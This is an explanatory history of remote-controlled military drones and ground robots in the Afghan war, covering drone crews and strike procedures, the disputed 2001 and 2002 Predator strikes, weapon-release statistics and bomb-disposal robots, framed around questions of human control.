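# Military robots and drones in Afghanistan, and the questions they raised about human control

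## Background: unmanned systems in the Afghan war and the meaning of human control

The war in Afghanistan lasted from October 2001 to August 2021. It was the first war in which armed drones, aircraft with no crew on board, fired on people. American and allied soldiers also used many ground robots, unmanned vehicles that a soldier nearby usually steers. People controlled nearly all of these machines from a distance, but several attacks still went badly wrong because operators, analysts or commanders misread what a drone's camera showed them. Those cases have since become part of the international debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

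### The war and its machines

The United States attacked Afghanistan on October 7, 2001, less than a month after al Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. It wanted to destroy al Qaeda and remove the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed the country and sheltered the group. The Taliban government fell within weeks, but the movement came back as an insurgency, and after 2009 the NATO force fighting it grew to well over 100,000 troops, most of them American.

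NATO ended its combat mission in December 2014. A much smaller force stayed to train and advise Afghan soldiers, while the United States ran a separate mission against al Qaeda and Islamic State. Officially, American forces could attack the Taliban only in self-defence, but they attacked often enough that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US drones hit Taliban more than terrorist networks despite end of Afghan war* (2016) described the United States as drawn quietly back into fighting the insurgency. Washington relaxed the rules in June 2016. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. The Dispatch's *How the U.S. Drone Warfare Program Evolved Over Two Decades* marks the start and end of the period with two drone strikes, one on the war's first day and one in Kabul on August 29, 2021.

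The two large armed drones most relevant here are the MQ-1 Predator and its bigger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. The Predator carried laser-guided Hellfire missiles. The Reaper, which entered service in 2007, carries Hellfires and 500-pound bombs. It has a wingspan of 66 feet, cruises at about 230 miles an hour and can fly as high as 50,000 feet, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020). Defense Media Network's *UAVs Drive Satcom Modernization* notes that most of the thousands of American and NATO drones in the region were far smaller, light hand-launched models used for reconnaissance. American forces also had more than 4,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan together by 2008, according to Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*. These robots were best known for bomb disposal.

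### Flying a drone from Nevada

A Predator or Reaper over Afghanistan had two crews. A launch crew at an airfield such as Kandahar, in the south, flew the takeoff and climb using a direct radio link, which works only while the ground antenna has a clear line of sight to the aircraft. The launch crew then switched on the drone's satellite terminal and handed control to a mission crew in the United States. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* describes this handover for the Air Force. At the end of the flight, the mission crew flew the drone back and the launch crew landed it.

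The mission crew most often sat at Creech Air Force Base, outside Las Vegas. The pilot flew the aircraft and commanded the mission. A sensor operator next to the pilot aimed the cameras and the targeting laser, and a mission intelligence coordinator gave both of them information. Flights could last almost a day, so crews worked in shifts.

Commands to the drones travelled by fibre-optic cable from Nevada to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, then by satellite to the aircraft, according to The Intercept's *Germany is the Tell-Tale Heart of America's Drone War* (2015), which draws on leaked top-secret slides. Video from the drones returned by the same route. Ramstein is within reach of satellites that cover Afghanistan, so the signals did not need a second satellite relay, which would have added delay.

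In 2000, when the CIA was using unarmed Predators to look for Osama bin Laden, the crews sat in Germany. Richard Whittle, a historian of the Predator, told The Intercept that once officials planned to fire missiles, a Defense Department lawyer pointed out that pulling the trigger on German soil would require German permission. The CIA therefore moved the pilots to the United States and kept only the relay in Germany.

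The signal lagged even with a single relay. SatNews (2009), reposting a *Popular Mechanics* report from Creech, puts the delay at two seconds, while an older item, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, cites an Air Force squadron commander who put it at six. Either delay is tolerable while an aircraft circles at altitude but not while it lands, so the launch crews had to be in Afghanistan. In Dubois's *MQ-9 Reaper keeps eyes on targets*, a sensor operator at Kandahar says that a delay during landing "could be detrimental to the aircraft". In an attack, the lag meant that the crew saw the ground as it had been a moment earlier, and the missile then took more time to reach its target.

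The camera also covered only a small patch of ground when zoomed in far enough to show what a man was carrying. Airmen compare the effect to looking through a drinking straw. Sensor operators at Creech described spending four hours at a stretch aiming an infrared camera at one vehicle. During that time, the camera showed them almost nothing of what was happening on the next road.

The video the crew watched also went to screeners, analysts at other bases who studied the images and reported what they saw. When a reporter for Air & Space Magazine's *The Intel Net* visited an analysis centre in Virginia, about 70 young enlisted analysts were working there in teams of six, discussing the images in a classified chat room and typing notes onto them. Their shifts had recently been cut from 14 hours to 10, after the mix of monotony and short bursts of concentration had burned people out. Clausen's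 article credits these analysts with being able to tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. That is the Air Force's own description of its people, and it is hard to reconcile with the Uruzgan strike of February 2010.

The ground controller in Afghanistan was a soldier qualified to direct air attacks (a joint terminal attack controller, or JTAC). The pilot spoke to the controller by radio, but much of the other communication was by text chat. *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, a long study of the Uruzgan strike on the research blog Geographical Imaginations, explains that the military liked chat because it was usually more reliable than voice, worked over poor connections, kept a record, and allowed several conversations at once. Crews and headquarters had multiple chat windows open. A judgement about what was on the screen could therefore pass through several people, some typing and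 some talking, before it reached the officer who had to decide.

### The steps of a strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix (identify the target), track, target (authorise an attack), engage (fire) and assess (check the result). Planned strikes go through much of this process in advance, at an air operations centre. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force article based on interviews with Reaper and Predator personnel, shows who carried out these steps when a drone supported troops on the ground, as in most of their wing's strikes.

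The drone crew, the screeners, or the troops themselves could find a target. To identify it, the crew and screeners studied its appearance and behavior and determined its exact location. They had to achieve positive identification, which meant reasonable certainty that it was a lawful military target. The sensor operator then tracked the target by keeping the camera on it. If the camera lost the target, doctrine required everyone to return to the identification step, and possibly to the beginning.

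People outside the aircrew authorised attacks. The pilot told the ground controller about the target, and the controller took it to the ground force commander, the officer in charge of the troops. The commander estimated the likely harm to civilians with a targeting specialist, and worked with a military lawyer to check the attack against the law and the rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. According to Thompson, the commander then sought approval from the nearest one-star general in the chain of command. The controller gave the crew a standard nine-line attack briefing and, finally, clearance to fire.

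The pilot squeezed the trigger, and the sensor operator held the laser on the target until impact, because a Hellfire steers towards the spot the laser marks. If a civilian walked into view after launch, the controller could still order an abort, and the sensor operator could steer the missile to empty ground by moving the laser. Afterwards the crew usually kept the aircraft overhead to film the result, and they and the analysts used the video to judge whether the attack had worked and whom it had hit.

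The whole sequence took anywhere from a few minutes to several hours, and it was less uniform than the article suggests. According to doctrine, when an armed drone finds its own target, the crew may complete the last steps without a lengthy approval process. In the Uruzgan case, a ground force commander cleared the attack. Throughout, though, one person made the decision and another fired, and the person deciding often relied on other people's descriptions of what the camera showed.

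### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Three ideas are easily confused in discussions of drones. *Remote control* means that a person steers the machine and operates its weapons from somewhere else, and still makes the decisions. *Automation of a function* means that the machine carries out a set task by itself, within limits that people have fixed. The Reaper was already considerably automated by 2009. According to SatNews, it could follow waypoints, hold an orbit at a given height, balance the fuel between its wings, and fly home after a lost link, a break in the connection to its crew. None of these functions selects a target. *Autonomy in selecting targets* means that the machine itself selects what to attack and attacks it, and only this makes it an autonomous weapon.

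A weapon can have a lot of automation without that kind of autonomy. The Hellfire missile, for example, steers itself, but towards a spot that a person chooses from second to second.

A human *in the loop* must approve each attack, while a human *on the loop* supervises a machine that can attack unless the person stops it. The armed Predators and Reapers of the Afghan war had many humans in the loop. The term does not cover how much the person approving an attack knew or had time to check, which was usually the problem in the Afghan cases.

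The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks, whatever the weapon. *Distinction* requires them to target only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. *Proportionality* forbids them to attack a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precautions* require them to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. All three duties depend on what the attackers knew or should have known at the time, so a strike that kills only civilians can still be lawful if the mistake was reasonable.

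Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, told his officers to limit air attacks on houses, including attacks that the law would have allowed.

The first duty that critics of autonomous weapons raised was distinction. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, told Scientific American in 2008 that he saw no way for autonomous robots to tell combatants from noncombatants. The article's supporting example, that computers could not pick out a cow in a barnyard scene, is out of date, since software now routinely recognises objects in pictures. But telling a farmer from a fighter requires judging what a person is doing and why, and trained people with hours of video failed at that in Afghanistan.

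### How much of the bombing came from drones

For most of the war, drones released only a small share of the bombs and missiles used in air attacks in Afghanistan. The Air Force counts each bomb or missile released rather than each attack.

| Year | Weapons released, all aircraft | Released by drones | Drone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4,163 | 255 | 6% |
| 2010 | 5,102 | 278 | 5% |
| 2011 | 5,409 | 294 | 5% |
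| 2012 | 4,083 | 506 | 12% |
| 2015 | 947 | about 530 | 56% |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Discloses RPA Strike Data* gives the drone figures up to 2011, and a later item in the magazine gives the one for 2012. Geographical Imaginations gives the totals for the first three years, and U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2010-2015 Airpower Statistics* gives those for the other two. The Air Force has since revised some of the older numbers by one or two weapons. The 2015 drone figure comes from a Reuters report that the newspaper Dawn carried in April 2016, the first to show that drones had overtaken crewed aircraft.

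The drones' share of weapon releases, shown in the last column, rose about tenfold between 2011 and 2015, mostly because crewed aircraft released far fewer weapons. Crewed releases fell from 5,115 to roughly 417, a drop of 92 percent, while drone releases rose by about 80 percent. The 530 drone releases in 2015 would have made up 9 percent of the total if crewed aircraft had kept bombing at the 2011 rate, and the drones' share would still have reached 41 percent if they had fired no more than in 2011. Drone releases peaked in 2014, at about twice the 2015 number, then fell along with crewed releases when NATO's combat mission ended.

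Reuters found that Washington's cap on troops in Afghanistan gave commanders a practical reason to rely on drones as the force shrank. Only about 200 of the nearly 1,000 people who operated and supported the drone squadron's aircraft had to be in the country.

The figures cover the Air Force but not the smaller drone fleets of the CIA, the Army and special operations units. Bombing later picked up again, and American aircraft released 7,362 weapons in 2018, more than in any year in the table. But as Air & Space Forces Magazine points out, the Air Force's later summaries combine drones and crewed aircraft in one total, so they don't show the drones' share.

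Counts of weapon releases also leave out most of what drones did. Staff at Creech told *Popular Mechanics* in 2009 that 97 percent of their missions were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Much of that work supported attacks by others. A drone crew could follow a vehicle for hours and describe it to a ground controller, who then called in a jet. The crew could also "buddy lase", holding the drone's laser on a target to guide another aircraft's bomb. The Air Force counts such a bomb under the crewed aircraft, even if the decision to drop it was based on a drone's video. In the Uruzgan strike, for example, a Predator crew watched three vehicles for hours, and Army helicopters fired the missiles.

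## The first armed drone strikes, 2001–2002, and the dispute over who could order them

The Predator started out finding targets for other aircraft. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, controllers in Italy could see a Serbian tank on the drone's video but the pilots could not, so the controllers had to describe the terrain and buildings by radio. The Air Force fitted a laser to the drone within weeks so that it could mark targets, according to Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011). In May 2000 General John Jumper, the head of Air Combat Command, announced "the next logical step", a Predator with its own missiles.

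Jumper's project originally had nothing to do with al Qaeda (*Hellfire Meets Predator*, Air & Space Magazine). Separately, an Air Force team began flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan on September 7, 2000, to help the CIA look for Osama bin Laden. Over Tarnak Farms, his compound near Kandahar, the camera showed a man analysts believed was bin Laden. Whittle dates a second sighting to September 28. The journalist Chris Woods, who later interviewed several of the officers involved, dates the sighting of a tall man in white robes, surrounded by guards, to September 25 (Woods (2015), in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*). According to an Associated Press report reposted on the website OODA Loop, there were as many as three sightings. None of these identifications is certain, because the analysts were judging from video.

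Even a certain sighting would have been hard to act on, because the plan relied on cruise missiles fired from submarines. Someone first had to check the coordinates and consult lawyers, and the missiles then needed time to reach Afghanistan. On September 28 no submarine was in position anyway. A drone carrying a missile could attack the man on the screen while he was still there. The CIA soon became interested in Jumper's project.

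A 1987 arms control treaty with the Soviet Union nearly stalled the project. It banned ground-launched cruise missiles, which it defined as unmanned weapon-delivery vehicles that fly by aerodynamic lift, and that definition seemed to cover an armed drone. While government lawyers considered the question, the engineers could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, so they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from the missile to the fuselage.

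The lawyers approved the project in December 2000. On January 23, 2001, the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a hilltop in California and fired an unarmed Hellfire into a tank three miles away, mainly to see what the launch would do to the fragile aircraft. The first live shot from a flying Predator followed in February. The CIA then paid for a copy of a building at Tarnak Farms as a test target. The Hellfire, an anti-tank weapon, punched through the wall and buried itself in the ground, and would probably have killed only someone it hit directly or someone standing very close.

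Officials disagreed over who should fire the Predator's missile. In July 2001 the White House told both the CIA and the Pentagon to have armed Predators ready by September 1. A presidential order prohibited assassination. The Nation's *A Brief History of Drones* (2012) explains that the law of war also has complicated rules on when civilians, including CIA officers, may use lethal force. Top officials met on September 4 but, according to the Associated Press, did not settle whether the CIA or the Pentagon should operate the aircraft, or whether the missile was lethal enough.

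Al Qaeda attacked a week later. Within three days an Air Force-led team was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators. Air Force crews were soon flying them for the CIA from a control station in the parking lot of the agency's headquarters at Langley, Virginia. Major General David Deptula, who helped run the air war, told Woods that in the rush "there had not been a lot of attention paid" to who was in charge of the drone.

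### The night of October 7, 2001

*How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014) gives the fullest timeline. When President George W. Bush announced the start of the war, at 9:30 p.m. Afghan time, an armed Predator was already heading for the home of Mullah Mohammed Omar, the Taliban's leader, on the outskirts of Kandahar. Captain Scott Swanson and Master Sergeant Jeff Guay were controlling it from Langley.

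The Predator drone circled over the compound for two hours. American planners decided against bombing the compound because they feared killing innocent people. Then a group came out, climbed into three vehicles and drove towards the city. The commanders were sure that Omar was in one of the vehicles, and the drone followed them.

By then the video was going to several places besides Langley. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war as head of U.S. Central Command, was watching in Tampa, Florida. Jumper, by now the Air Force's chief of staff, was watching in a Pentagon basement, and General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, came in from time to time. A third feed went to the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, where Lieutenant General Charles Wald directed the air campaign. Wald could not talk to the drone's crew, and he could not see the video because the Americans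 had put the screen in the building next door to keep the new weapon secret from the French and Saudi officers who worked a few feet from his desk.

The convoy entered Kandahar at 1:10 a.m. and stopped a few minutes later at a compound, where some of the passengers went inside. At 2:12 Deptula, Wald's deputy, told his staff to get a direct line to the CIA. Fighter-bombers were due overhead at about 3:10. Deptula was amazed to hear that Franks intended to decide personally whether to bomb the building, since he thought the decision was Wald's. Wald was less surprised. He knew that Bush and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had told Franks to treat civilian deaths as a strategic matter, because they could make the war look like an attack on Afghans and on Muslims generally.

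Then an unfamiliar voice on a speakerphone said, "Cleared to fire." Wald thought someone in a surveillance plane was talking to the fighter-bombers, and ordered them to stop. A flurry of phone calls established that the clearance was for the Predator. Wald demanded the drone's video immediately. An officer objected that the system was classified, and Wald told him to bring it in anyway.

The crew's Hellfire hit a vehicle outside the building, killing "a couple of men" according to Whittle's 2011 account and several according to Woods's. The Americans assumed the dead were Omar's bodyguards. Omar escaped. According to Woods, Wald was so furious that he threatened to call off the night's bombing.

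### Was permission missing, or did too many people give it?

Seymour Hersh first made the episode public a week later in *The New Yorker*. In a passage that CNN's *America Strikes Back* (2001) read on air, he wrote that the CIA "did not have the authority to push the button" and that officers at Central Command had to decide. Other outlets shortened this account, including CBS News, whose *Unmanned Bombers Over Afghanistan* reported that the CIA could not get permission to fire, which could suggest that the drone never fired.

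In Hersh's own account, which he gave to CNN, Franks consulted his military lawyer and wanted to be surer that the man was Omar. He therefore had the Predator fire in front of the building, apparently to see who would come out and to get a good picture. Buncombe (2001), in *CIA 'had the opportunity, but not the authority'*, retold the story in much the same way for British readers. Even in the October 2001 version, then, someone had approved the missile, but permission to bomb the building was missing.

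Whittle and Woods blame a muddled chain of command rather than legal caution. Deptula told Woods that F-16s with 1,000-pound bombs had been two minutes away, and that he could see no rationale for "shooting an empty truck" instead. Hersh's account includes one, whether or not it was a good one. The tests in California suggest another, which is that a Hellfire fired through the wall might well have left Omar alive unless the engineers had improved the warhead by then.

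Who gave the order is still disputed. Whittle's 2011 paper states flatly that Franks did, citing Franks's memoir, but his 2014 article says only that the command came "from someone elsewhere". Woods reads the memoir as giving Central Command the final say, though Franks also complained in it that the operation had involved Central Command, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA, when combat needs "one line of authority". Deptula told Woods that "a degree of uncertainty" remained, and The Intercept (2015), summarising Woods's book, said that nobody is exactly sure. Franks seems the likeliest, since he had reserved the decision about the building for himself and, if Hersh is right, asked for the shot at the vehicles, but none of these accounts identifies the voice on the speakerphone.

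The accounts agree on the outline. A Predator followed a convoy that the Americans believed was Omar's, its crew in Virginia hit a parked vehicle without an order from the air commander, and Omar got away. His presence is not quite certain. Deptula called it "98-percent probable", although Hersh said that people on the ground later confirmed it. Deptula also remembers watching the missile hit with Wald beside him, but Whittle writes that the two men had no live video. They could both be right if the screen arrived just before the impact.

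Five days later, a CIA drone almost bombed a team of the agency's own officers, according to the memoirs of Gary Schroen, a former CIA officer whom Woods cites. CIA analysts had apparently mistaken the team for al Qaeda. By mid-November the CIA's drones had reportedly fired 40 Hellfires in Afghanistan. All aircraft together made an estimated 6,500 strikes in the three-month air war.

### The three men at Zhawar Kili

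Zhawar Kili, near the Pakistani border, was a guerrilla base during the war against the Soviet Union and had also been used by al Qaeda. American aircraft bombed it in January 2002. On February 4, a CIA Predator fired a Hellfire missile at a small group on a hillside and killed three men. A senior official told The Washington Times (2002) that Central Command had asked the CIA to watch the area after the bombing, and that the agency had done so for several hours before the February strike.

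Nobody had recognised the men. The official said the image was fairly close up but not good enough to show faces. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld said the operators had watched perhaps 10 to 20 people for some time, until three of them moved off among rocks and trees. The operators drew on weeks of watching similar sites and judged from behaviour and equipment that these were al Qaeda. Officials told The Washington Times that the others had shown deference to a man in Arab dress and that the group seemed to be making security arrangements. A Pentagon official said they were meeting and "simply were not picking things up from the ground".

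The official was answering the villagers, who said the men had been collecting scrap metal. *The Nation* names them as Daraz Khan, about 31, Jehangir Khan, about 28, and Mir Ahmed, about 30. Reporters spoke to their families, and John Burns of *The New York Times* saw the graves. The men had gone up to look for shrapnel and bomb fins from the American air strikes. A camel load of this scrap sold for about 50 cents.

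Height seems to have played a part in the identification. The first official account, in *CIA missile said to kill suspected al Qaeda leader* (2002), described the target as taller than the men around him, and people began to wonder whether the CIA had killed bin Laden. The Nation gives Daraz Khan's height as 5 feet 11 inches, tall for the area but six inches shorter than bin Laden. But *US missile killed peasant, says report* (2002), Dawn's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, identifies Mir Ahmad as the tall man.

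Bad weather kept American troops away from the site for days. More than 50 of them then searched it and found human remains, ammunition, an empty box for a hand-held radio, and English-language papers that included airline schedules and credit card applications. Rear Admiral John Stufflebeem, who presented the finds at the Pentagon, said they suggested that "these are not peasant people up there farming".

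This is weak evidence about the three dead men. According to Myers (CNN, 2002), the soldiers had cleared snow for some 200 yards around the point of impact. They had also searched caves and a nearby village, in an area where armed men had trained for years. Stufflebeem conceded that people or animals had reached the scene before the soldiers. Officials also told The Washington Times that local people supported the Taliban and knew that the United States paid compensation for mistakes. That might be a reason to doubt the villagers, but it doesn't identify the dead. Dawn recorded that a Pakistan-based news agency had already reported three dead civilians by February 7, before any American soldier had reached the site.

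Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke called it "an appropriate target" and said in the same answer, "We do not know yet exactly who it was" (CNN, *Clark, Stufflebeem Hold Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). One military official believed that the missile had killed an al Qaeda finance director, but would not name him. Investigators hoped to identify the remains by DNA, but Dawn's *Top Al Qaeda man killed, says report* reported that a senior official doubted they ever would, because samples from relatives were too hard to get. American officials never publicly established who the three men were and, according to The Nation, never claimed that the men were armed.

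### Several headquarters, one video

The Pentagon also gave inconsistent accounts of its part in the strike. AccessWDUN's *Pentagon says victims of missile strike probably `not innocents'* (2002) includes some of these statements, and more followed.

| Date in February 2002 | Speaker | Central Command's part in the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Myers | Held "lots of discussions" with others, who concluded that the target was valid |
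| 11 | Stufflebeem | Was "not actively participating or coordinated" with the strike at the time |
| 11 | Rear Admiral Craig Quigley, Central Command | "Compared notes" with the CIA and did not object, but could not veto an attack |
| 12 | Myers | Coordinated closely with the CIA, as it did almost continuously |
| 14 | Unnamed officials in The Washington Times | Watched jointly with the CIA, and both agreed that the men were al Qaeda |

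Quigley's version is probably closest to the truth, because it is consistent with most of the others. Officers at Central Command in Tampa could have watched the men for hours and agreed with the CIA without having any formal say in the strike or the power to stop it.

Rumsfeld said that Central Command controlled nearly everything American forces did in Afghanistan, but not the CIA's armed Predators. His only explanation was that the agency had been flying them before the military arrived and "we just left it". When a reporter asked whether the CIA could fire without going to the military first, he declined to answer for the agency and said that the Pentagon did not give other agencies their authority.

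In October 2001, the general in Tampa claimed the final decision over a drone whose crew was at the CIA. Four months later, the CIA made the decision and the command in Tampa could only comment. When a CIA Predator killed its target in Yemen in November 2002, the military gave the final go-ahead, according to Woods (2012). A person chose to fire in each case, but live video let senior officers in different places follow the same target, which made it easy for them to join in a decision even though no one had settled whose decision it was.

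Arming the drone left less time to decide whether to fire. Stufflebeem explained that when Predators were unarmed, the target had sometimes gone by the time another aircraft arrived, but a crew with its own missile could fire at once "rather than lose this opportunity". A reporter asked why the Americans had not sent soldiers to find out who the men at Zhawar Kili were. Stufflebeem replied that this might have made sense if a team had been standing by close to the site, but that the missile was probably the best weapon available there at the time.

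After the strike, the split between the CIA and the military made it hard to get answers. Central Command investigated a missile that the CIA had fired, and Rumsfeld said he did not know whether the CIA was investigating too. Pentagon briefers defended the decision, though they said another agency had made it using information they had not fully seen. The CIA gave no briefings. When a reporter asked whether someone from the agency could take questions, Clarke said she was happy to ask but thought she knew what the answer would be. A UN investigator later criticised the agency's secrecy.

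## Ground robots: from cave searches to bomb disposal, and why armed ones stayed out

In 2002, while CIA crews flew Predators over Afghanistan, American soldiers on the ground cleared caves with grappling hooks, a technique from the Second World War. General Jack Keane, the Army's vice chief of staff, saw pictures of this and could not understand why nobody was using the robots the military had paid for. NASA, whose engineers had worked on an earlier prototype, says this led to the arrival of the first PackBots in July 2002. The PackBot was a tracked robot the size of a suitcase, made by iRobot, now better known for vacuum cleaners.

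### Hermes and Fester

Colonel Bruce Jette, who led the Army's robotics team, brought several PackBot prototypes to eastern Afghanistan. One of them, Hermes, was a foot tall and three feet long. It went ahead of soldiers into many of the dozen caves along a dry riverbed at Qiqay, near Khost. According to CBS News' *Robots Draw Rough Duty*, an operator outside steered it with a joystick while watching the pictures from its two cameras.

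Hermes weighed 42 pounds, enough to set off a buried mine, and stood high enough to catch a tripwire at foot level, so a trap that the operator missed on camera would probably destroy the robot rather than a soldier. The operator had to rely on the cameras to spot traps set higher up. Hermes drove through two tunnels from end to end and found nothing dangerous. Soldiers then went in to map the caves and work out how much explosive they needed to destroy them.

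Fester had a harder time at Narizah, near the Pakistani border. While a squad waited outside a mud-walled compound, Fester went in and drove into a wooden beam. The villagers watching burst into giggles. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Afghanistan, a new robosoldier goes to war* also reports that metal in some of the area's caves disrupted the robots' communications. Staff Sergeant John Petree, who had to carry the 40-pound machine in his rucksack, thought it "could be lighter". His battalion was looking for an al Qaeda operative, Saif Rahman Mansour, but did not find him.

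The prototypes cost about $40,000 each and ran on two batteries that each lasted an hour. CBS News wrote that they could carry a shotgun and a grenade launcher, but The Christian Science Monitor listed weapons among the planned upgrades. Neither outlet describes a robot carrying a weapon in Afghanistan or finding a mine, a trap or an enemy fighter there. The searches showed that when the radio worked, soldiers could send a robot in first and get usable pictures back.

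Jette's statement to CBS News that nobody had ever used a robot in combat before was too sweeping. *Small Ground Robots Effectiveness and Acquisition Strategy*, a report by Bedell, an Army colonel, traces remote-controlled weapons back to the "land torpedo" of the First World War, a vehicle full of explosives meant to drive into German trenches. American forces had also used robots against bombs and mines in Bosnia and Kosovo.

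### How PackBot and TALON dealt with bombs

The robots were soon used more for roadside bombs than for caves. American and allied forces recorded 2,677 roadside bomb incidents in Afghanistan in 2007 and 8,994 in 2009, according to Scientific American's *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* They mainly sent later models of the PackBot and the larger TALON, which was made by Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts firm that the British company QinetiQ bought.

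The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which bought and maintained ground robots for the Army and Marine Corps, describes both machines in its *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011). The bomb-disposal PackBot weighed 68 pounds and the newest TALON weighed 168. Both ran on tracks at up to five or six miles an hour, and their batteries lasted three to four and a half hours. Each had several cameras and a jointed arm with a gripper. The PackBot's arm could reach 80 inches and lift 30 pounds close to the body, but only 10 at full stretch.

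Operators steered the robots by radio. Insurgents could also set off bombs by radio, so American forces carried jammers, which could interfere with the robots. The office moved one model to a higher frequency in 2008 for this reason. TALON operators could attach a fibre-optic cable when the radio was unusable. Joseph Dyer, iRobot's chief operating officer, told Scientific American that when a robot lost its signal, someone had to go out and get it, "which is not a popular thing".

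Operators also had to stay close. Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, calculated that if someone in the United States steered a ground robot by satellite, the video would take about a quarter of a second to arrive and the command another quarter of a second to return. A robot moving at three feet per second would travel 18 inches in that time, far enough to hit a bomb just around a corner. Concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signal, so in a town the operator had to be within a few dozen yards. The operator might be in danger, unlike a drone's mission crew in Nevada. Bedell notes that a second soldier often had to stand guard because the operator was watching a screen.

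Bomb disposal usually began when soldiers spotted a suspicious object or someone told them about one. They then called a specialist team, but some units first sent a MARCbot, a 35-pound wheeled robot with a camera but no gripper, to check whether the object was a bomb. If it was rubbish, this could save them hours of waiting for the specialists.

The specialists stayed out of blast range and drove a PackBot or TALON up to the suspected bomb. Some armoured trucks could lower a TALON to the ground by remote control, so nobody had to get out. The operator looked at the object from several angles, and could move things aside with the gripper or use a sensor to check for traces of explosive. If it was a bomb, the operator could try to disable the firing device. It was often simpler to put an explosive charge beside the bomb, back the robot away and set off the charge to destroy the bomb. A water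 charge could instead break the bomb apart, ideally without setting it off. The robot could then collect pieces as evidence.

If the ground was too rough for a robot, a technician in a heavy protective suit might have to walk up to the bomb. According to Bedell, all the American ground robots in both wars worked by remote control, with one operator for each robot. The operator decided what was a bomb and what to do about it.

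### More than 2,000 robots in Afghanistan

Most published totals for ground robots combine Afghanistan with Iraq, where the military used large numbers of them earlier. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007) gives a separate figure for Afghanistan in 2003 of 22 robots, including 12 PackBots, with no repair service. The later combined totals come from the same office. *UGVs in the Fight* (2011), a briefing by Lieutenant Colonel Dave Thompson, the Marine who ran the office, repeats most of them.

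| Date | Afghanistan alone | Iraq and Afghanistan together |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 22 | no figure |
| 2004 | no figure | 162 |
| 2005 | no figure | 1,800 |
| 2006 | no figure | 4,000 |
| 2007 | no figure | 5,000 |
| 2008 | no figure | 6,000 |
| 2009–2010 | no figure | 7,000 |
| About early 2011 | more than 2,000 | more than 2,700 |

The last row comes from Seffers's *Robots Arming for Combat Duty*, which gives more than 2,000 robots in Afghanistan and 700 in Iraq. The apparent fall from 7,000 is probably mostly a difference in counting. *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018) quotes an Army manager who said the Army had bought more than 7,000 robots in over a decade, so the joint totals may well include machines that were in training, in storage or already destroyed. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* gives a still higher count of about 12,000 robots in Iraq alone at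 the end of 2008, twice the office's figure for both wars.

The Afghan figure for 2011 is more reliable because Thompson also gave it. In *One in 50 Troops in Afghanistan Is a Robot*, Axe calculated that this meant about one robot for every 50 American troops, and wondered how many of the robots were unused because they were too flimsy or nobody needed them.

Repair records suggest many ground robots were in use. By late 2011 the military had five robot repair shops in Afghanistan, at Bagram, Kandahar, Sharana, Camp Leatherneck and Mazar-e-Sharif. Bagram's 12 staff received 60 to 100 robots a week in the fighting season and about 20 in the quieter months, according to Fouche (2013), in *North Carolina National Guard members learn nuts and bolts of robots*. Most needed a new camera part, or a new arm or gripper because someone had tried to lift too much. But the military police in the same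 article had been at Bagram for almost six months before anyone trained them on a PackBot, and they did not know when they would use one.

Almost a third of the robots issued in 2009 and 2010 went to units other than bomb disposal and combat engineers. Soldiers used robots to look under and inside vehicles at checkpoints. One unit sent an M160 ahead of the crewed vehicle that normally led the search for bombs. The M160 is a six-ton machine that beats the ground with a rotating flail to set off mines.

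Convoys took PackBots with them to check objects that were, in one officer's words, "suspect but not suspicious enough to request explosive ordnance disposal". Thatcher (2012), in *Robots to help TF Muleskinner Soldiers counter IED threat*, reports that soldiers at Bagram trained for at least 20 hours with a laptop and a video game controller before taking a five-hour test. Nobody had passed the test yet, but one battalion was already taking the robots on missions. By then, each PackBot cost about $180,000, more than four times as much as the 2002 prototypes.

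### Did the robots save lives?

Ground robots very probably saved lives in Afghanistan, but nobody seems to have published a count. In the clearest Afghan case, shown in a video that Thompson played at a trade fair, a powerful roadside bomb destroyed an M160. The magazine *National Defense*, quoted by Axe, pointed out that the bomb would otherwise have hit the crewed vehicle behind it.

The best numbers are for Iraq and come from the office that bought the robots. In 2006 robots there went on 30,000 missions and helped find and clear 11,100 bombs, and 150 robots were destroyed, or one for every 200 missions. The number of robots destroyed is not the number of lives saved. Without a robot, a team might have kept its distance and blown up the bomb some other way, or a technician might have approached it and survived. A robot that came back undamaged might also have saved someone, by doing a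 job in which one wrong move would have killed a person.

The robots' makers gave individual examples. In a television report by Bearden, a former Marine who now worked for QinetiQ said he had lost five TALONs in seven months in western Iraq. Asked whether he would otherwise have lost five soldiers, he said only that it was possible. An iRobot executive showed "Scooby Doo", a robot that had completed 17 bomb missions in Iraq before insurgents destroyed it.

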